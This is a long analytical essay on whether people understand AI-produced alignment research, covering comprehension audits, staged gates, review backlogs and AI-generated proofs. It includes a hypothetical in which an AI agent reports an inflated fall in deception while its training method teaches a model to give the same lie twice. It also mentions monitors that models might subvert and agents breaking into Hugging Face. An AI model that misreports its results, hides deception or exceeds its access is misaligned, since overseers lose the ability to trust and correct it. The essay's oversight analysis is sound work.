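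To apply the idea to a field, Lin and colleagues suggest writing down what a responsible person must understand, how to test it without AI assistance, and what failure looks like. For software engineering, one test is to diagnose a bug an examiner has planted, and one sign of failure is that people hand every fault back to the AI. Lin and colleagues include similar entries for healthcare and education but none for AI research.

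Lin and colleagues describe their threshold for understanding as abstract by design, and they give no pass mark or method for setting one. They leave it to future work to specify precisely which kinds of understanding oversight needs and to study which kinds automation erodes. When people fall short, they say, an institution should redesign the work, change the human role or give the responsibility to someone able to carry it. None of these necessarily stops the work, and Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal lacks a binding gate.

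The right minimum also depends on what oversight has to achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together than either people or AI would alone. People taking over a failed training run need to know how to stop it and return to a saved version, but they can't detect that a method has hidden a model's deception without knowing what the method does to the model. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need the power to act as well as the understanding to see that action is necessary. So the people a gate names must be able to hold a technique back.

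A demanding standard can also backfire. Lin and colleagues warn that people who must constantly demonstrate understanding start giving stock answers or find ways around the requirement. They advise reserving heavier demands for work that is new, uncertain or high-stakes. A lab can do this by requiring people to show more understanding as a technique gets closer to use.

### An invented example: training a model to give the same answer twice

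In a hypothetical case, an AI agent proposes a training method that sharply reduces deception on a benchmark.

The benchmark consists of 1,000 questions that the original model answers correctly when asked plainly. A test program asks each question twice, once plainly and once with a reason to lie, such as a sales target. It counts the model as deceptive whenever the two answers conflict. The original model's answers conflict on 310 questions. The agent's method rewards the model for giving the same answer both times. After training, 40 pairs conflict, and the agent reports that deception has fallen from 31% to 4%.

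Before each use of the method, named people must answer the following questions without AI help, perhaps in an oral examination by independent auditors.

| Before | Question | Answer that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment on a small, isolated model | What does each step do, and what exactly earns a reward? | Nobody can say without asking an agent, or the code contains a step that the write-up omits |
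| | What does the benchmark count as deception? | "Whatever the test program flags" |
| | What could the trained model reach if it behaved badly? | Outside systems, or data that other teams train on |
| A large training run | What will the method do to kinds of deception outside the benchmark? | People's written predictions turn out no better than guessing the same fall everywhere |
| | What else could have lowered the score? | Nobody has tested the likeliest alternative |
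| | Which other safety checks might the method weaken? | A check relies on the signal that the training removes |
| A release | When does the method fail, and how would anyone notice? | Nobody can name a condition, or the failure would leave no visible sign |
| | Why does it work, and what result would count against that explanation? | A more worrying explanation fits the evidence equally well |
| | Who can withdraw the model, and what would replace it? | Nobody has the authority, or no earlier version is ready |

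People need to understand a technique better as it moves from small experiments to large runs and then to release, because mistakes become harder to undo. Researchers can delete a small isolated model. They also learn how a method works partly by experimenting with it, so a lab that demanded a full explanation beforehand would block the work that could provide one. A large run is expensive, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw that reaches a trained model may require retraining and may never be found. After release, users will put the model in situations that nobody tested.

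In this example the team can answer the questions for a small experiment. The method stops before the large run, when someone asks what else could have lowered the score. It rewards agreement, and a model can agree with itself by telling the truth twice or by telling the same lie twice. A researcher therefore goes through the 270 pairs that no longer conflict. In 180 of them both answers are true. In the other 90 both are false, including the answers to the plain questions, all of which the original model got right. If the remaining 690 pairs are still true, the share of questions with at least one false answer is

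$$\frac{40 + 90}{1000} = 13\%$$

The method has helped, but much less than the agent reported. It has also caused the model to give false answers to 90 plain questions that it used to answer correctly. The team would have to find out whether the model is lying on those 90 or has lost the knowledge.

Asking about other safety checks might also have stopped the method. If the lab catches lies in daily use by asking a model the same question twice, that check would miss all 90.

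A method stopped for this kind of reason can still be revised. The agent could add a reward for true answers and try again, and the people who found the fault now know one way the method fails. If a lab treated every stop as a rejection, its researchers would learn to claim they understood methods when they didn't.

### Techniques that nobody fully understands

Labs have always used techniques that nobody fully understands, and a critic of the gate can fairly ask why AI-invented techniques should face a stricter test. Engineers began using batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network, in 2015. It was already standard practice by 2018, when Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues found in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* that the inventors' explanation had little to do with its success.

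Physicists have used some simulations despite their "epistemic opacity", the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term for a process whose steps the responsible person cannot follow in time to make a decision. Schliesser (2026), who discusses the term in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, suggests weighing the value of a result against the effort of following every step. On that view, a lab that insists on full understanding will sometimes spend more effort on it than the understanding is worth.

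This is a good argument against a gate that requires a theory of deep learning, but a much weaker one against a gate that requires knowledge of a technique's design and limits. Bodkin and colleagues make this distinction in their proposed standard. Contributors must thoroughly understand a system's design, what its code does and how the work proceeded, and must be familiar with the main results. They need not explain what happens inside the model, or the root causes of its behaviour, beyond what the industry already knows. Batch normalisation would have met this standard, because engineers knew what it computed, saw that it sped up training and learned that it worked badly with very small batches of data, even though they had no correct account of why it helped.

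Labs have to work out the details themselves because no other industry has a standard they can copy. Nuclear operators, for instance, must pass examinations, but the engineered systems they are tested on have well-understood principles. Bodkin and colleagues observe that an AI system's behaviour is much harder to infer from its design.

People may know less about an AI-invented technique than a human-invented one, even if it is no harder to understand. Someone who invents a method has usually tried versions that failed, and so knows roughly when it doesn't work. Schliesser discusses a comparison by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which an AI reaches its answer as if by helicopter and nobody learns the terrain on the way. When agents submit the best of about 150 attempts, as they did in the August experiment, their human colleagues may know nothing about the rest. The requirement to understand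 how the work was done therefore matters more when the inventor is an AI.

The distinction between design and root causes is least convincing for alignment techniques. If batch normalisation fails, training goes badly and someone notices. But a technique against deception can fail by producing a model that deceives more skilfully, which improves its scores. Here the lab most needs to know the root cause of the model's behaviour, which Bodkin and colleagues leave out. Before release, a lab should ask for at least one experiment that can distinguish a model that has become honest from one that has learned to hide its lies. Reading the 270 pairs in the invented example was a simple experiment of this kind.

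Sometimes nobody will be able to devise one. The lab could still use the method, as long as it doesn't count the better score as evidence of honesty and keeps its other safeguards as strong as if the score had never improved. It could also ask the same questions about risky techniques its own staff invent, which would answer the charge of a double standard.

### Machine checking and the Riemann hypothesis

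People may not need to understand a result that a computer can verify. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of Lean's code, the kernel, starts from basic axioms and checks the chain of logic for gaps. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

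The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified "both the statement and the proof", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied on three standard axioms and no other unproven assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

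Nobody understood the whole proof at that point. Alpöge spoke of presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also confirmed a 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length, that appeared on 25 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes efforts to write explanations that specialists can follow, which were not needed to establish the theorem.

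Checking was enough because people needed to understand only the statement of the theorem. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some known exceptions, all have real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained a formal definition of this. According to unwire.hk, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement rather than something easier. Once people agree on the statement and the kernel accepts every step, no later observation can overturn the theorem.

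The claim that a training method makes a model less deceptive holds only if the code matches its description, the scores are correct, the benchmark measures deception, and the result carries over to larger models and real use. Later observations can overturn it. A machine can check the code against a precise description and recompute the scores, but it cannot confirm that the description captures what people mean by deception. In the invented example, a flawless checker would correctly certify that conflicting pairs had fallen from 310 to 40, even though 130 questions would still get a false answer.

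Mathematicians also had to check that a formal statement meant what they intended, but the statement was short and they had long agreed on its meaning. Alignment researchers have no comparable agreement about what deception means, and they would have to apply any definition to a system whose possible inputs nobody can list.

Checking a technique could still often substitute for understanding it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. He thinks much of the field is like this, and that AI researchers could use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. The rest includes conceptual questions that people can only think through, and he considers humanity's record on such questions much weaker. Deciding what a deception benchmark should measure is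 at least partly a conceptual question.

A lab can therefore use automated checks to answer some of the gate's questions. If a checker has confirmed that the code gives the reward its designers specified, people don't have to trace every line and can spend the time asking whether that reward is the right one.

### The Fields medallists' complaint

Some mathematicians object to proofs that nobody understands, even when the proofs are correct. On 11 September 2026, days after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories acknowledge that AI can now solve major problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight (quoted in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*,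 2026). They regard the trouble in mathematics as part of a wider problem for scientific and creative professions (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, 2026).

Their complaint is about the purpose of mathematics, not the reliability of the proofs. It does not show that a lab acts unsafely when it uses a checked result that nobody understands, because a lab wants understanding mainly to catch errors, though it may have other reasons. Zhu and colleagues argue that people need understanding to choose goals and accept trade-offs, even where AI checks its own work better than they could.

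Sanderson (2026) writes in *If math is more than proof* that proofs become a poorer proxy for understanding once AI can generate them without it. A working alignment method used to be a similar proxy, because the researcher who invented it and wrote the paper could almost certainly answer questions about it. Labs could take that understanding for granted, but now they have to test for it.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists and argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. He notes that the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and that it may take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof. He is right that understanding can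 be spread across many people, and a gate should allow for that. But mathematicians wrote the classification piece by piece, so somebody presumably understood each piece when it was new. An AI-produced result may contain pieces that nobody has ever understood, and a lab needs to find them before it relies on the result.

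## Examining research teams on work their AI agents did

A lab that requires people to understand a technique needs a way to check whether they do. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed the comprehension audit, in which independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI. The meeting resembles a thesis defence or a design review. A team that cannot explain its work must stop developing it, and the lab must hold back anything that depends on the work, until the auditors confirm that the team understands it.

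### What a team has to know

Auditors examine one "contribution" at a time. A contribution is a piece of work that changes the lab's products or beliefs and that a person or team is accountable for, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how the lab trains its models. It can be any size, and may include the output of hundreds of agents. Whoever directed the agents and accepted their results answers for all of it.

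The team passes or fails together, and different people can answer for different aspects. How much they must know depends on the subject.

| Required depth | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design; how the code behaves; how the work proceeded | Detailed answers, including on unusual cases, failures, trade-offs and reasons for changes |
| Familiarity | Main findings; analysis of the results | How the team got the results, what went wrong and which anomalies it found |
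| Limited | What happens inside the model; root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry already knows |

The standard is strictest for code and process, where people can most easily lose track of what agents did, and looser for findings. That suits software engineering better than alignment research, where misreading a result can do as much harm as misreading the code.

### From onboarding to the meeting

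Auditors need the technical ability of subject-matter experts, and the lab has to train them much as it would train new researchers, so a brief visit is not enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for outside audits. Bodkin and colleagues think the second level would be enough. It gives auditors months of deep access and the authority to interview staff. A lab could also use its own audit staff, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares in-house, outsourced and mixed arrangements. Either way, auditors should rotate between teams.

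Once trained, the auditors follow the lab's work as it happens, including code changes, experiments and requests to approve large training runs or releases. They also look for signs of inattention in code reviews, and can read transcripts of people's sessions with agents to see how precise the instructions were, whether anyone questioned an agent's choices, and how long people looked at the output. Nobody has yet piloted the measures based on transcripts, so auditors should use them only to decide where to look.

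The auditors can do a limited number of audits each period. They choose some contributions because the work is important or novel or shows warning signs, and others at random. Then they read the specifications, code, results and development history without telling the team. If they find good evidence that people understood the work, or decide that the risk is low, they can drop the audit and write a short "screening report" explaining why. They may not drop a randomly chosen audit, since that would bias the sample. They also may not fail a team without meeting it.

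If they go ahead, the unit responsible for the work proposes attendees. The auditors compare the list with the development records and can summon anyone who played a material part. The meeting has to happen soon enough that the team cannot learn beforehand what it should already have known. Bodkin and colleagues do not specify a number of days, so a lab must set its own limit. If the unit misses the deadline, the contribution is marked "Unable to Assess" and, until the meeting takes place, is subject to the same restrictions as after a failure.

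The meeting lasts about 90 minutes. Contributors may use tools, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned after they finished the work, because the auditors are judging what the team understood when it approved the contribution. The auditors ask open questions, repeat the answers back to check that they understood, and follow up wherever an answer seems to lack substance. The auditors may prepare with AI but must question and grade from their own understanding. They make allowances for contributors who are anxious, disabled or speaking a second language.

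### Grades, appeals and what a failure stops

| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody can answer adequately on every important aspect | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a noncritical part, or a departing expert left it | A manager must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding in an important part | The team pauses development, and the lab pauses the release of every system that depends on the work |

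The pause also covers internal use, which matters because labs use their models for research before releasing them. An executive takes responsibility for the remedy, and the restrictions end once the auditors verify it. If a unit fails repeatedly or on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. After that, they or their managers can appeal to an audit review board, which might be a regulator, a body that accredits auditors or an oversight team inside the lab. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team would have had time to study before a second examination. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal, so a lab cannot use one to release a model. The board also tracks how often auditors drop audits,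 how consistently they grade and whether they rely too much on AI.

If the expert on a piece of work has left, the auditors check the records to confirm that the person was responsible for it. Anyone who continues to extend the work must show within a fixed period that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

The rule's deadline applies only to people who keep changing a system, so it misses systems that a lab depends on but nobody changes. If the only person who understood a deception monitor left and the lab kept running it, no deadline would apply. A lab adopting the rule should apply it to every important system in use and name a successor before the expert leaves.

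### How much a random sample can reveal

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a lab's contributions would fail an audit. One chosen at random then passes with probability $1-p$. If the auditors examine $n$ contributions and the outcomes are independent, all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of 10% and 22 audits, this gives $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or about 90%. Bodkin and colleagues calculate the number of audits needed for other cases:

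| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A small sample is therefore good at exposing a widespread loss of understanding, but it is poor at ruling one out. To see what 22 clean audits would prove, find the failure rate at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

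$$(1-p)^{22} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/22} \approx 12.7\%$$

A lab that passed all 22 audits could still have a failure rate as high as about one in eight. It would need 59 audits without a failure to lower this upper bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, the chance that 22 audits find at least one failure when the failure rate is 10% drops from 90% to 68%, and a clean record is compatible with a failure rate of about 25%.

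How the auditors spread their sample also matters. Imagine ten equally productive teams, one of which understands none of its work while the other nine understand all of theirs. Auditing every team twice would certainly reveal the problem, if the auditors missed nothing. But if they did all 22 audits on two teams picked at random, they would find it only one time in five.

Random selection may also improve teams' behaviour, because any team could be examined next. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

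### Techniques to examine every time

A lab can use a random sample to estimate how common poor understanding is across its teams, but it can't rely on that sample to find out whether anyone understands the particular method it uses to make a model honest. Suppose a lab produces 200 contributions in a quarter, including six alignment techniques that its next release depends on. If auditors choose 22 of the 200 at random, there is a 49% chance that they examine none of the six.

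The consequences of failure also vary greatly. A lab may waste some computing time if nobody understands a change that speeds up data loading, but if nobody understands its main test for deception, every model that the test cleared is in doubt. A lab should therefore examine each of the six before relying on them, and use random audits for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues' procedure allows this because auditors can select by importance, and they recommend reporting targeted and random audits separately. Mixing them would distort the estimate for the whole lab.

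A team that knows it will be examined will prepare. Preparation would spoil a random audit, which is meant to reveal how people normally work, but it does little harm before a release, when the lab mainly needs somebody to understand the technique by the time it goes into use. The auditors should still record which answers the team learned only while preparing, because such gaps suggest that people approved earlier steps without understanding them.

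### Case A: a good explanation of the wrong program

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate their grading rules with two fictional audits, which they generated with the model Claude Fable and then edited. Because the audits are fictional, they are not evidence that real auditors would apply the rules well.

Case A is the team described earlier whose lead was wrong about runs that stopped early. The team's experiment harness chooses which model to pass to other teams by combining scores for accuracy, tests of whether old abilities still work, and a safety filter. The lead explained this well. Separate pass marks had stalled too many experiments, so the team combined the scores and tuned the weights on six earlier sets of runs. But when the auditor asked to see where the harness excludes runs that stop early, a contributor found that it instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the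 completed runs.

Suppose the three scores count equally and the best completed run scores 84, 90 and 93, for an average of 89. Another run scores 92 for accuracy and then crashes. The harness fills in the other two scores with the medians, say 88 and 90, which brings the crashed run's average to 90. The crashed run wins, so other teams receive a model that never went through the safety filter.

The team passes on design but fails on implementation. The contribution fails as a whole because the fault is in the step that sends models to other teams. Before the harness may promote any more models, the team must find out whether the harness ever promoted a run that stopped early, correct the scoring, and show the auditors that the team understands the code.

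A fixed questionnaire would probably have missed the gap. The outcome also depended heavily on the examiner, because an auditor who had not thought about crashed runs would have heard a fluent account and passed the team. Grading took some judgement too, since a contributor found the right answer by reading the code during the meeting. The team still failed because its lead had been wrong about a critical step and nobody knew whether the fault had already done damage.

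### Case B: a bad analysis that passes

In Case B, three people have written the evaluation report for a model that the lab is about to release. The auditors notice from the logs that the team ran one set of benchmarks twice, and that the first run showed a six-point swing on a reasoning benchmark. The engineer says the cause could have been a data-ordering bug, competition for the shared computers, or chance. A second run with a new random seed on a reserved machine gave a normal score, and the team reported that one. Finding the cause would have taken about two days, and the lab needed the report that week for the release.

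The auditor asks what justified leaving out the first run. The engineer believes it was an outlier but admits they can't justify that. Nobody entered the anomaly in the bug tracker.

The team passes because the engineer knew what had happened, could list the likely causes and explain the decision, and recognised the flaw in the analysis when the auditor pressed. Bodkin and colleagues treat the flaw as poor scientific judgement, which calls for recommendations and coaching. They want a failing grade to mean only that people have lost track of their own work, and they think teams will be more honest about mistakes if admitting one does not fail them.

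Keeping that signal clean is worthwhile, but a lab that does so must not treat a pass as evidence that the results are sound. If both runs were equally good measurements, the best estimate for that benchmark would be about three points from the score the team reported. If the benchmark had measured deception, the team could have discarded an unwelcome result without justification, days before a release, and still passed. Somebody else has to judge the evidence, by reviewing it or by repeating the experiment.

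Another auditor might also have graded Case B differently. Under the rubric, a team fails on analysis if it gives "meaningfully incorrect" answers, and the engineer had wrongly told the auditor that the reported numbers did not depend on the cause of the swing. In Case A, a wrong answer counted heavily towards failure. Auditors may find it hard to distinguish misunderstanding an analysis from doing it badly, and only a trial with several auditors can show how often they would agree.

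### A pilot and its cost

No lab had run a comprehension audit when the paper appeared, and none appears to have run one since. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rubrics as immature. The closest equivalent is a programme OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four outside organisations will study OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, all about whether models subvert control and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Goodfire will analyse models during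 training. The assessors can talk to researchers, but none of the four projects aims to test what those researchers understand.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot. Two outside auditors would spend two weeks learning about the lab and then conduct about two audits a week together until they had done at least 22. They estimate the auditors' time at about 1,000 hours. If four people from the lab attended each 90-minute meeting, the meetings would take 132 staff hours. Reading and responding to reports would bring the lab's total to about 150 hours, excluding its work on onboarding and access.

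Each audit would therefore take roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours. At that rate, examining the six crucial techniques in the earlier example would take about 270 auditor hours and 40 staff hours. The whole pilot would take six person-months of auditing, compared with 24 for Apollo Research's project (six people for four months).

The estimate leaves out the largest potential burden, a delayed release. The pilot would not include binding restrictions, so it would not measure that burden or show whether a lab would accept it.

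Before starting, the lab and the auditors would register these criteria for success:

- The auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of the grades for individual topics, and at least 90% of the time on whether a topic shows any minor gaps.
- Preparation fits its time budget in 90% of audits.
- At least 90% of meetings take place within the agreed time.

They would also record how often auditors find minor gaps, test whether the warning signs predict those gaps, and survey participants on how much time they spent and whether they changed how they work.

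The requirement for agreement on grades is weak if nearly every topic passes, because two auditors will then agree most of the time whatever they base their grades on. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, which meets the target. A pilot should also report how often the auditors agree on the topics that at least one of them marked down.

### Where the safeguards hold and where they do not

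A team that never understood its work could cram between the notice and the meeting, probably with an AI tutor. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, an agenda the team has not seen and the freedom to ask follow-up questions. These measures should work well for large contributions, since nobody can absorb six weeks of agents' code in two days, but they will work less well for small ones. With a strict limit on notice they mostly hold up, but a lab that allows ten days will mostly measure how well its people study. The auditors also look for signs of understanding in documents written during the work. Design notes are weaker evidence than they once were, because agents can write convincing ones. A transcript in which a researcher challenges an agent's choice is better evidence.

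The protection against captured auditors is much weaker today. Auditors who depend on a lab for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits by outsiders the lab does not choose, which would solve much of the problem, but they concede that auditors currently depend on labs volunteering. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with it.

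Restrictions on staff interviews would be a particular problem for comprehension audits, which consist mostly of conversations with employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. An auditor under those terms could not freely call in a contributor for an interview. Terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also bar Apollo Research from publishing information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the finding can be established independently. A lab with similar terms could therefore keep the reasons for a failure from the public.

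Honest auditors may still lack the time or knowledge to ask the right questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Comprehension auditors would examine one contribution at a time, and they would have to be able to justify each grade themselves. But the proposed pilot gives them only about 45 hours per contribution, they face the same volume of AI output as the teams they examine, and two weeks is a short time to learn how a frontier lab works. The safeguard is credible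 for a few carefully chosen audits with real experts, but few such experts are available to hire.

Audits could also produce scapegoats, with individual engineers blamed for systems that their employer pushed them to build too fast. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the whole team is responsible, that managers and executives must provide the remedy, and that the lab must not punish anyone or lower their performance ratings over a failure. These rules are sensible, but they will only work if people believe them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. It also reports that one of the two says former colleagues are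 now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, researchers with that fear will give auditors guarded answers, which auditors may mistake for ignorance. The promise of no blame will probably not hold unless someone outside the lab can enforce it. Reports could also identify gaps by topic without naming the person who gave the wrong answer.

An audit that everyone passes may be the hardest failure to notice. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if their pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the researchers understood their work or the test was too easy. Surveys of ordinary software teams suggest that gaps should be common. Inc. Russia reports that only 26% of the 377 software professionals surveyed by the publication LeadDev in 2026 were confident that they understood AI-written code as well as human-written code. According to TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit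 to shipping AI-generated code*, 81% of teams in another survey admitted to merging AI-generated code that they did not fully understand, though the company behind that survey, TestMu AI, sells software testing. Neither survey measures how many teams would fail an audit, and frontier labs may do better. But if a quarter of a lab's contributions deserved to fail, competent auditors would pass 22 in a row only about once in 560 tries, so a perfect record should prompt a check of the auditors.

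The pilot could include such a check. The lab would ask six groups of researchers to spend a day reading an agent's summary of a project they had never worked on, and then sit the examination as if the project were theirs. It would remove names from the records so that the auditors could not tell these groups from the real teams. If the auditors passed most of the six groups, their passing a real team would be weak evidence that the team understood its project. If the auditors failed all six, the lab could be 95% confident that they catch at least 61% of teams that know this little. Assuming they catch only 61% of real failures, 22 clean audits would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 21%.

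## Pacing automated research to what people can absorb

An audit can show whether a team understands one piece of work, but it can't help a lab whose agents produce far more than its people have time to read. Pacing is meant to deal with that volume, and it can take two forms. A lab can set a backlog limit, which restricts how much unreviewed AI work it lets accumulate, or a group of companies or a government can set a speed limit on AI progress as a whole. Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about speed limits. These give people time but don't ensure that they use it to review research, so a lab could obey a strict speed limit while its backlog grew every week.

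### A pile of 1,800 findings

Suppose a lab's agents produce 300 findings a week, each a short report with code and data. Thirty reviewers have 20 hours a week each for reading them, and a proper reading takes four hours. Every week they get through

$$\frac{30 \times 20}{4} = 150 \text{ findings}$$

and the other 150 pile up. After 12 weeks 1,800 findings are unread, and the reviewers would need another 12 weeks to read them even if the agents stopped work.

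If people read findings in the order they arrive, at the end of week 12 they are just finishing those from week 6. A finding that arrives at the end of week 7 isn't read until the end of week 14. By then the agents have produced another 2,100 findings, any of which may build on it. If it turns out to be wrong, somebody has to work out which of the later findings are wrong too.

To absorb research, people also have to connect results with one another. Each reviewer in the example reads five findings a week. If the lab assigns them at random, any two findings have about a one in 30 chance of sharing a reader, so two papers that rest on the same mistaken assumption will usually go to people who never compare them. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors of this kind. It helps to give one reviewer everything on a topic and to set aside time for discussion, but if each reviewer spends four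 of the 20 hours on discussion, the group reads only 120 findings a week.

Anthropic expects to run into this limit. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it, the company writes, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development."

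METR found no such bottleneck in its 11-week study of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR saw no sign of a significant obstacle to further progress in capabilities. Both statements can be true, because review slows a lab down only if work has to wait for it. If agents build on unread findings, the lab will not notice any delay, so the absence of a bottleneck is weak evidence that people are keeping up.

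### Ways to deal with the pile

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cap output | Agents deliver 150 findings a week and people read them all | The lab loses half the findings, and teams pack more into each report |
| Review a sample | People read half and write off the rest | A serious flaw has an even chance of escaping |
| Add reviewers | Sixty trained people can read all 300 | Training takes experts away from reading, and output may grow again |
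| Rely on AI summaries | People read 300 one-hour summaries with time to spare | Everybody misses whatever the summaries omit |

Of these options, only a cap ensures that people can read every finding in use. The lab should set the cap in hours of reading, because a team could evade a limit on the number of reports by merging two findings into one report that takes eight hours to read. The cap should apply only to what agents hand over, leaving them free to experiment in isolation. People would gain little from studying every failed attempt, but reviewers need to know how many there were.

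As in audits, sampling can't guarantee that any particular finding gets checked. Suppose six of the week's 300 findings contain a serious flaw and reviewers spot every flaw they come across. If they read a random half of the findings, they catch three of the flaws on average and all six only 1.5% of the time. Sampling is therefore reasonable for work that nothing important depends on.

Hiring more reviewers takes time to help. Suppose the lab hires 30 newcomers who at first each need eight hours per finding and five hours a week of an experienced colleague's time. The experienced reviewers then read about 112 findings a week and the newcomers 75, so the backlog grows by about 112 a week and reaches roughly 1,350 after 12 weeks. Once everyone works at full speed, the 60 reviewers can keep up with the 300 new findings each week but have no time left for the backlog. If stronger agents then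 double their output, the lab needs 60 more reviewers.

In this example, reading all 300 summaries takes 300 hours and leaves 300 hours for reading 75 findings in full. If the summaries reveal more than a third of the flaws, the lab misses fewer than it would by reading a random half of the findings in full and ignoring the rest. But unlike a random sample, which misses flaws of every kind, summaries consistently miss the kind that the AI itself doesn't recognise, and those flaws may recur across the whole body of work. People who read mostly summaries also get less practice at finding errors for themselves.

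Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so this is a good argument for adding AI review to human reading. But the AI would have missed the other two-thirds, which makes the finding a poor argument for replacing human reading.

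### What mathematics shows about absorption

Mathematicians have recently had to absorb AI results unusually quickly. When OpenAI gave its collection of open problems to a stronger model, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows roughly how long each stage of absorption takes. Certifying the proof took a day and producing the much shorter version took five, but people were still writing explanations for specialists after that. Checking could keep pace with the AI because machines did most of it, but human understanding could not keep up.

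The shorter version may do more to help people absorb the work than extra readers would. At an invented reading speed of 100 lines an hour, the original 17 million lines would take one person 170,000 hours, or about 85 working years. The 76,000-line version would take 760 hours, or 19 weeks. A fifth remedy for the backlog could therefore be to have agents spend some of their effort simplifying results. If they could cut the reading time for each finding from four hours to two, the 30 reviewers would keep up with all 300.

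The remedy is safer in mathematics than in alignment research because a proof checker can test the shortened proof. No program can confirm that a simplified account of an experiment has kept the details that would make a reader suspicious, so reviewers should still go through the original code and data for some findings.

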